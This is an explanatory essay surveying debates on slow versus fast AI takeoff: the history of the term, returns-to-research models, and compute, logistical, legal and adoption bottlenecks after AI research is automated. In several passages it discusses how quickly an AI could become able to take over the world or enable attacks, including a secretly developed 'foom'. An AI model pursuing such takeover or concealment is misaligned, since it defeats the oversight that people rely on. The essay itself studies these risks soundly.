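# Slow and fast AI takeoff, and whether bottlenecks can delay dangerous capabilities after research is automated

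## What do slow and fast takeoff mean, and which interval is in question?

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts months or less. The subject has become practical because AI companies already use AI to help build its successors and talk of handing over more and more of that work. *Research automation* is the stage at which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. People who study catastrophic risk want to know how soon after that stage someone could use AI to mount attacks or build weapons that are beyond anyone's ability today. *The interval* is the time from research automation until a given dangerous capability is usable in the world.

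Estimates of how long takeoff would last range from weeks to many decades, partly because people disagree about how research works and partly because they choose different events as its start and end. These different choices are easiest to see in the history of the term.

### From Good to Christiano

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, Good only implied that the process repeats, with each system building a more capable successor.

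Good's passage gives no duration. In the 2026 paper, the duration depends heavily on the *generation time*, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the next. If each generation takes three months to build, progress arrives only four times a year, even if each new system improves on the last by a larger factor than before. Capability can grow towards infinity by a fixed date, as it does in certain economic models, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. The paper predicts that growth will stop accelerating when the generation time can shrink no further.

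The length of a takeoff became a prominent issue in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on a blog. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be proposing that a single AI could grow, within about a week, from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He estimated this growth at about sixty doublings of capacity, or roughly one every three hours. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

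Yudkowsky did not insist that the rise would take a week. He expected an AI to need some years to reach the critical point, and he wrote that his argument would still hold if the "foom" (the debate's word for the sudden rise) lasted two years. He and Hanson also measured progress differently. Hanson measured total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as the power to hit small targets in a large space of possible designs or futures, and he counted time in processor steps. A two-gigahertz chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he considered that whole range a narrow window. An AI that has designed a remarkable weapon but has no means of building it has made little progress by Hanson's measure but a lot by Yudkowsky's.

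Hanson remarked that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. A long interval is therefore of little use if people do not know it has begun.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic definition of takeoff as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, to superintelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Bostrom argued that the speed depends on the effort going into improving the system ("optimization power") and the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). According to *Superintelligence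 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, he expected effort to climb steeply after a crossover point at which the AI itself supplies much of it, while resistance probably falls.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, returned to economic output as the measure. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's history of the dispute. That is growth of just under 3 percent a year, compared with about 19 percent for a four-year doubling and 100 percent for a one-year doubling. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, broadly because weaker forms of a technology tend to come first and to be useful already, but he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

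These scales do not match. A three-year takeoff is moderate for Bostrom but slow in current usage, and Christiano's test concerns the order of two events more than any length of time. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes how writers came to use "slow" to mean "smooth". It argues that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because useful AI arrives earlier and starts speeding up research earlier. Astral Codex Ten compares a smooth takeoff to Mount Everest, whose face is gradual and continuous at every millimetre but still too dangerous to ski down.

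### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Christiano's test also mixes what AI can do with what people let it do. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, distinguished *capability takeoff*, how fast AI abilities grow, from *impact takeoff*, how fast AI's effects grow in a particular domain. Impact takeoff depends much more on bottlenecks and deployment decisions.

Davidson's 2023 model measures takeoff from when AI could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. AI may be able to do a job well before it is used for it. For example, it may be clever enough to be a plumber long before anyone connects it to a suitable robot. Davidson guessed that if AI stays under human control, it would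 take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 percent. New technologies usually spread slowly, workers and organisations facing replacement would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions.

He held that view only weakly and made two exceptions to it. He expected impact to follow capability closely within AI research, because the laboratories want the help and face little regulation in using it. He also expected impact to grow faster than capability if AI systems turned against human control, because human decisions would limit the systems' effects until the systems found a way around those decisions.

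If the economy takes ten years to change, we can also infer little from that about how soon a single attack could happen. Most firms have to adopt a technology before it shows up in economic statistics, whereas an attacker needs it to work only once. Those statistics can therefore make danger seem further away or closer than it is, depending on whether a particular weapon takes less or more time to develop than the average business takes to adopt the technology.

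*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to forecasters predicting different ones of these. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. The survey predates the last few years of progress, so the 69-year gap is more informative than the dates themselves. Rewording a question without changing its definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, much less than this gap. But even people who share definitions, training and data still disagree.

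### Years of progress per year

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to time, so she proposes to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. She defines one year of progress as the average yearly advance that scientists and engineers have made over the last twenty years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Takeoff speed is then the number of years of progress these fields make per calendar year once AI has taken over all the thinking these people do, which Cotra places in 2028 for the sake of argument.

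In her fast picture, fully automating AI research starts a feedback loop that produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely changes. The new AI then takes only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or the emulation of whole brains on computers.

A slow takeoff has a feedback loop too, but it starts only once machines have also taken over the physical work behind AI. The loop runs more gradually, and its effects appear in the physical world before AI can do everything a scientist does. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

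Cotra suspects that most people who doubt catastrophic risk expect no takeoff. On this view, automating science speeds up research and development modestly, or only keeps it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. She thinks many policy disagreements stem from differing views of how much AI will speed up research and development. For example, a six-month lead in AI lets a country dominate its rivals if AI fits centuries of weapons development into those six months, but not if it fits in only eight months' worth.

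We can use this yardstick to convert a belief about speed into a delay. Suppose human researchers would need twenty more years to develop a weapon. It would arrive in a little over thirteen years at 1.5 years of progress per calendar year, in two years at ten, and in about ten weeks at a hundred. This calculation assumes that every part of the work speeds up equally, which people who stress bottlenecks deny.

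This measure needs some adjustment for dangerous capabilities. Its interval starts when AI does the thinking for *all* the hard sciences, which may be well after AI has automated AI research. It also averages over fields that could behave very differently, and it leaves out software, so it doesn't count a cyberattack that needs no new physical technology.

### Three spans inside the interval

It helps to cut the interval into three, because people often quote a forecast for one piece as though it covered the whole.

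The *research span* runs from automated AI research to broadly superhuman AI. Most of the classic argument about takeoff concerns this span or one close to it. Davidson's best guess, for example, is that going from AGI to superintelligence would take one to twelve months, although he starts from AI that matches professionals at practically all mental work, a later milestone than research automation. Estimates depend heavily on the starting point, and Cotra notes that people who expect AGI soonest tend to define it less strictly, so they report a longer takeoff than they would under a stricter definition.

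The *expertise span* runs from broadly superhuman AI to mastery of a particular dangerous field, such as the design of pathogens. Its length depends on whether the necessary knowledge already exists in a form AI can learn from, or whether someone must first run experiments to find it. There may be no span at all, and mastery can even come before broadly superhuman AI, since an AI system can master one field while remaining unremarkable in others. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did this years ago.

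The *execution span* is the time from having the expertise to having a working weapon or carrying out a successful attack. Somebody has to obtain the materials and equipment, then build, test and use the weapon.

A forecaster can consistently expect a very short research span and a long execution span. Davidson comes close to this, with a few months to superintelligence and a decade of economic deployment. A hypothetical forecaster might allow six months for the research span. For a new type of military aircraft, she adds six months for expertise and five years for execution, so her interval is six years. For an attack on a computer network, she adds nothing for expertise and a week for execution, so her interval is barely more than six months. She believes in a fast takeoff in both cases. People who hold Cotra's fast picture would reject the five years, because they expect a sufficiently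 advanced AI to shorten execution too. That disagreement is much more about factories and laboratories than about AI research.

### Technical, logistical and legal bottlenecks

A *bottleneck* is an input or step that limits a whole process however much the other inputs improve. Three kinds matter for the interval.

*Technical* bottlenecks are delays from experiments and missing knowledge. A baker who changes a sourdough recipe has to let the dough rise before finding out whether the change helped. Ten more bakers can try ten more recipes, but none of them gets an answer sooner. Similarly, Astral Codex Ten observes that when a large training run takes months, researchers have to wait that long however many AI assistants they have.

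*Logistical* bottlenecks come from materials, equipment and production. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone arriving in ancient Rome with the complete plans of a stealth bomber. Even if every Roman were eager to help, it would take centuries to build up the coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries needed before anyone could assemble the aircraft. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that a superhuman engineer would find shortcuts, perhaps robots that build factories or microbes that do the manufacturing.

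*Legal* bottlenecks come from rules, permits and enforcement. A self-driving car may be good enough for the road but still have to wait for government approval.

Real delays often have more than one kind of cause. The law requires drug trials, for example, but patients' bodies would take just as long to respond if no regulator existed. Abolishing the requirement would remove the time spent on paperwork, but much of the delay would remain.

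Legal bottlenecks also differ from the other two in that they slow down only those who have to wait for permission. Yudkowsky has said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, and Astral Codex Ten stresses that he was not joking. His reasoning is that carmakers need approval to sell the cars, while AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone's approval.

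## Why do some people expect a slow takeoff?

People expect a slow takeoff for different reasons. Some think that AI research will be hard to automate fully, or that each advance will take more resources than the last. Others accept that AI may soon outperform human experts, but doubt that hospitals, factories and governments can put it to use quickly. Rapid progress in AI research would be strong evidence against the first group's reasons, but almost no evidence against the second's.

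### Weaker versions come first

Christiano's 2018 case for a slow takeoff rests on two claims. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it usually arrives earlier. The second is that a somewhat worse AGI would affect the world almost as much as AGI itself. If both claims are true, AI will transform the economy before anyone builds a system capable of explosive growth. For example, an AI too weak to double world output in a year might still raise it by 50 percent. Christiano expected this weaker AI to arrive years before the stronger one, rather than months or decades. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that improves itself slowly will come before one that does so quickly.

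Christiano thought this argument had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The counterargument he rated highest compares humans with chimpanzees. If an AI just short of human level resembles a chimpanzee, it will be of little use, and a slightly better one will bring abrupt change. Christiano answered that natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, so it did not favor chimpanzees that were a little better at science. AI developers do try to make each system as useful as possible, so he expected them to find useful systems between the chimpanzee and human levels.

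Other researchers doubt that language models are a weaker version of AGI. They think the important ability is to invent new concepts, notice one's own mistakes, and repeatedly build on the results without going astray. A system that could do this indefinitely might become radically superhuman within a couple of years, even if earlier AI had only modest effects.

Economic growth is also an awkward way to test for continuity. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can improve gradually yet have no major effect on the economy until shortly before it transforms it. Suppose AI produces 1 percent of world output and everything else grows by 3 percent a year. If AI output triples every year, a four-year doubling of world output finishes shortly before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff barely counts as slow by Christiano's definition. If AI output grows tenfold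 every year, the first one-year doubling begins after about thirteen months, before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast even though growth is just as smooth.

The continuity argument mostly concerns the time before AI takes over AI research. It gives people reason to expect that powerful AI will already be at work in the world by then, but it sets no minimum on how long the research after that will take. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano himself now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. The argument could therefore be right even if AI research progresses very fast, so it doesn't guarantee a delay.

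### Friction in the feedback loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees with much of the case for a fast takeoff. He thinks AI is becoming central to building AI, and he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, but he doubts the feedback loop. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three requirements for an intelligence explosion: models can keep improving themselves, the improvements get bigger each time, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, so that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

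Part of the friction is that AI can do only narrow research alone. An agent can run experiments to lower a model's *loss*, which is its error in predicting text. But people don't always find a model with lower loss more useful, and a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert says that over 90 percent of the challenge of post-training (the work on a model after it has learned to predict text) is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, where improving one skill can easily damage others. He thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about "AutoML", a set of techniques for finding model designs automatically, but these techniques never changed his job.

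Coordinating many agents is also a problem. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can get more out of thirty or forty, but few could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to produce similar ideas, so Lambert expects extra agents to add less and less. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* formally models a limit of this kind. In the usual model, an explosion depends on whether extra research effort overcomes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If there is a limit to how much research can usefully happen in parallel, an explosion also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit.

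The last source of friction Lambert describes is office politics. People at AI companies decide who gets computing power, and he doubts they will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments from start to finish. He considers this a minor obstacle, and a company could remove it by choosing to give AI systems that computing power.

These arguments draw on an older idea, the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which holds that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. As evidence, Allen cited patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is weak evidence about AI, because the supply of human inventors depends on births and schooling, whereas a company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips can run. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues more broadly that every feedback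 loop eventually meets a limit. Smartphone sales, for instance, grew explosively from 2010 until the market was saturated around 2015. This is surely right, but it doesn't show where the limit lies for AI, and a loop that stopped only after producing vastly superhuman systems would still have been an explosion.

Lambert's choice between a straight line and an exponential also leaves out other kinds of growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't go to infinity in finite time. Friction could therefore prevent that extreme while progress still accelerates.

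Some of the friction would delay the automation of AI research instead of lengthening the time between automation and dangerous capabilities. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers, along with the time to run experiments. As long as that intuition has to come from people, AI research has not been automated. After automation, the only problems that can slow progress are those that would remain with no humans involved, such as duplicated ideas, slow experiments and the difficulty of finding enough good tasks, which Lambert thinks AI managers will also face.

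### Diminishing returns in the data

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates from measurements that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. If "sustain itself" means that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to yield another of the same size, then each improvement now yields a follow-up only a tenth to a fifth as large, which yields a smaller one in turn. Together, these follow-ups would add between 11 and 25 percent to the original gain.

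Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's case in four claims: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of the research process; each gain in AI capability speeds up research less than the one before; faster progress will take exponentially more computing power and money; and there is no sign yet that progress is speeding up. Naam adds that developers may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is similarly doubtful about large numbers of agents working in parallel.

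Later evidence counts most against the claim about acceleration. In November 2026, after three months inside Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Smith cautions that METR relied on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on data that outsiders cannot see. He reports another analysis, by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who doubt that an explosion is likely but find that progress has accelerated. They also find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last, which supports Naam's claim about resources.

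Progress can speed up even if the loop cannot sustain itself. AI could double the speed of research once without accelerating it further, if each new improvement were harder to find. Continued acceleration would refute Naam only if spending did not grow just as fast. He says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are badly needed.

Lambert and Naam are both arguing about the research span, and both would be wrong if AI research became dramatically faster and stayed that way. Even if they are right, the world may not be much safer. Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and the blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, predicts that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. Steady progress can also produce dangerous capabilities, because each one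 requires only AI that is good enough for one particular job.

### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains why he now expects it by 2030. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI will improve similarly fast at AI research, because in both fields it can check its answers and practise thousands of times.

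One objection is that AI excels at only part of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs these abilities. Mathematicians want to understand things and often value a problem for the theory it inspires, while AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains better models, even if nobody can explain it. An AI that tries thousands of ideas and borrows from neighbouring fields could therefore do more for AI research than for mathematics.

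Patel's argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) conflicts with Lambert's claim that automatable research is too narrow. Patel responds to a version of that claim from Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning fuzzy goals into scores that an AI can't cheat on. He suggests several scores that would track general ability, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also regards loss on unseen text as the basis of progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

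He also argues from history that work on a narrow target can lead to a general advance. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to beat existing translation systems, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. These are good examples, but they are also the famous successes. Other methods, such as Lambert's example of AutoML, raised scores without changing much else.

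Wu's objection was also about data, since somebody has to create what a model learns from. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better ways of filtering text and producing artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in other subjects. This finding weakens the idea that AI must wait for chemists or lawyers to teach it, but it doesn't show that an AI can balance many goals at once, as Lambert's best researchers do.

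Despite his forecast, Patel thinks today's systems are worse than humans at almost everything, and he calls it naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all office work. But he claims that AI that excels at AI research could fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into one year, and that the results would be general even though the skill that produced them was narrow.

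People who expect a slow takeoff and people who expect a fast one disagree less than their arguments suggest. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50 percent.

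### Adoption and the cost of mistakes

Even if Patel is right about the laboratories, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect slow change outside them. In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat invention, application and adoption as separate processes that run at different speeds, with adoption slowest where mistakes have serious consequences.

Narayanan defended this view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra. He thinks AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside real organisations, which takes time, and people may not want it tested on them. The consequences of errors also matter. Narayanan found the report-writing tools of the day more useful than the shopping agents because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake has already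 spent somebody's money.

Many past technologies were adopted slowly. Electric motors appeared in the late 1800s but took about fifty years to transform factories, according to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*. Railways increased the number of horses at first, because goods still had to get from the station to the door. Sometimes the obstacle has little to do with engineering. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of London Underground train drivers, who earn close to twice the national median although the technology to at least partly replace them has existed for decades.

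The need to learn on the job would lengthen the expertise span, since an AI could not master a field from inside a data centre. Cotra suggests that AI might instead learn from games, code and simulations, where experience is easy to get, and apply the skill to messier tasks. Narayanan agrees that strong results of this kind, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his speed limit. A breakthrough in AI research could therefore undermine this part of his case.

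The argument about reluctant users concerns the execution span, and it could hold true even after almost any breakthrough. Narayanan predicts gradual effects on the rest of the world "no matter what happens inside AI companies". Cotra replies that she and Narayanan are asking different questions. AI takes a long time to replace the last job because the most cautious adopters set the pace. She wants to know where the first explosive consequences will appear, and regulation and customers' preferences don't hold back harmful uses the way they do helpful ones.

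Her answer is convincing for AI companies and for attackers who can try many times. An AI company can use its own models for research without having to persuade a hospital or a bank first. An attacker who can make a thousand attempts needs only one to succeed, so he can use tools that would be too unreliable for a travel agency. The risk of mistakes can still hold back an attacker who gets only one chance, or whose first error would give him away, because he needs tools nearly as reliable as a hospital does.

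Narayanan replied that some of these dangers, especially pandemics, are serious even without AI, and that it was unclear how much AI would add. He also said he would substantially revise his views on sudden effects if AI systems inside the companies were working at the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. By August 2026, according to figures that Patel cites, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. This is some of the evidence Narayanan asked for, although leading research doesn't necessarily involve controlling a budget.

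### Growth and the slowest sectors

The economist Tyler Cowen concedes more than Narayanan does, writing in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that none of his views rest on pessimism about what AI models can do. He guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. An economy growing at 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent would be about 16 percent larger after thirty years, but most people would not notice the difference from one year to the next.

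His main reason is that AI will make some things abundant and leave others scarce. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines would still depend on how fast regulators approved them. Sectors that improve slowly, such as government, also tend to take up a growing share of the economy, a pattern economists call *cost disease*. The Gradient gives the example of an economy that consists only of writing essays and constructing buildings. If writing became a hundred times faster, the economy might only double, because more essays can't substitute for buildings.

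Cowen also borrows the *O-ring model*, in which the weakest performer limits the whole group. A basketball team with one hopeless defender will keep conceding points, however good the other four players are. When AI systems and people work together, he expects the people to become the weakest performers and to waste much of the machines' extra intelligence. In an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he adds that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of everything else matter more, from energy supplies to sluggish institutions. The same page quotes a different worry from Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that AI might help the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. If few great discoveries are left to make, even the research and expertise spans will bring less progress than expected.

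Part of Cowen's case is historical. American growth has rarely been far from 2 percent a year, through all kinds of inventions, and he admits he can't fully explain why. In an interview, Patel asked what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who was told that growth would one day reach 2 percent and objected that there were bottlenecks. Cowen said he and the farmer would agree it was going to take a long time. Growth did stay slow for more than three thousand years, but the farmer would have been wrong to treat the rate he knew as permanent. The 2 percent rate may not be permanent either, since it comes from a period when humans did all the research.

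People have also forecast AI badly by expecting the future to resemble the past. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams sympathises with the sceptics, but he thinks that none of their arguments is decisive and that the best ones are only about the speed and scale of change. Cowen's doubts, however, are about how people will use AI, not about the capabilities that the forecasters underestimated.

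Cowen's argument applies to the execution span, so it would hold even if the research span were extremely short. It works best for whole economies. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) describes a future in which AI radically transforms coding and mathematics but leaves other fields largely unaffected. The economy as a whole might then grow at an ordinary pace, while anyone whose plans required only code or mathematics would face almost none of Cowen's bottlenecks. Someone building a new missile would still face most of them, because they would need metals, machine tools and a trained workforce. The O-ring model also applies to criminals. A group that has to rely on careless accomplices will gain less from a brilliant AI adviser than one person who can carry out the whole attack from a computer.

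## Could shortages of compute, data and time hold back automated AI research?

Once AI systems do all the work of AI researchers, office politics and the scarcity of human talent stop mattering much. But the systems still need chips to run experiments on, data to learn from, and time for each training run to finish. A severe enough shortage of any of these could stretch the research span to years, even with millions of AI systems doing the research.

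### The software feedback loop

A company can improve its AI by using more computing power ("compute") or by developing better software, which includes model designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Getting more compute usually means building chip factories and data centres, which takes years, but a company can start using better software almost immediately. The quickest route to a fast takeoff is therefore a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more chips.

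*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how automating AI research could speed up further research. AI systems become able to do every task in AI research, and a company runs many copies of them. They find ways to get the same performance from less compute, or better performance from the same compute. The company can then run more copies, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and these look for further improvements.

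Automated AI research could start with an enormous workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI system produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power than today's systems. Such an AI might need far more at first. Forethought notes that if an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand people.

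Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow AI research. Ideas get harder to find, and people who work in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts. Experiments need compute and training needs data, and the supply of both may grow slowly. Some tasks may be hard to automate, which would matter most before AI does the whole job. Finally, some steps, especially long training runs, simply take time.

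### When each improvement pays for the next

Researchers use a number called the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, to compare the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total effort spent on improving the software doubles. Quality counts as doubled if the software lets the same chips do twice as much research.

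Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two AI researchers, which together write two papers a month. The pace after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Papers needed for each new doubling | *r* | Papers for the first three doublings | Months for each doubling |
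|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many as the last | about 0.6 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2 times as many | 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.5 times as many | about 1.7 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

When *r* is below 1, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows down. When *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and software keeps doubling every two months. When *r* is about 1.7, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total. Physical limits would push *r* below 1 before that happened, but nobody knows how much better software could get first.

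Progress can still be very fast when *r* is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of software after AI automates AI research takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 32 times better in ten months. If *r* is 3, the same improvement takes about ten weeks. Progress will keep accelerating only if *r* is above 1, but a company could develop very dangerous systems within a year in either case.

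Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* is 2, doubling research effort makes software four times as efficient. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which covers computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It compares growth in the number of papers published in each field, used as a measure of research effort, with estimates of how quickly researchers had reduced the compute needed to train a system to a given level.

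The uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields both include values below 1, and one goes down to about 0.4. Counting papers is also a crude measure of effort. Language models use "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, so some of the research behind language models is counted under another field.

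Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at the estimated levels and no other bottleneck appeared. In their model, software quality *A* grows at a percentage rate proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, where λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives *r*. Averaging the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after eight or nine doublings.

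A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Duplicated work should make the pace less than double, and Ho and Whitfill describe such values as unrealistic. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. But the calculation leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers start work, which Forethought guesses could shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two months.

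Another weakness of these models is that they treat a large enough crowd of mediocre researchers as equal to a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly, because the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

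Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, and efficiency barely does. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training. If the latter were scarce, an explosion would be less likely.

### Can more thinking make up for fewer chips?

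The data behind the estimates of *r* come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to added compute. The transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If software progress would have been half as fast with fixed compute, *r* would be halved, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to one of 0.6 to 0.95. Ho and Whitfill consider a larger correction. AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, so under one standard economic formula, adding researchers without adding compute yields only a third of the usual return. This correction puts all their central estimates of *r* well below 1.

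This correction assumes a particular relationship between compute and researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that relationship from what companies had done. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which is how far companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

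In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software explosion unless each improvement in software makes the next one easier to find. But if improvements did become easier to find, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

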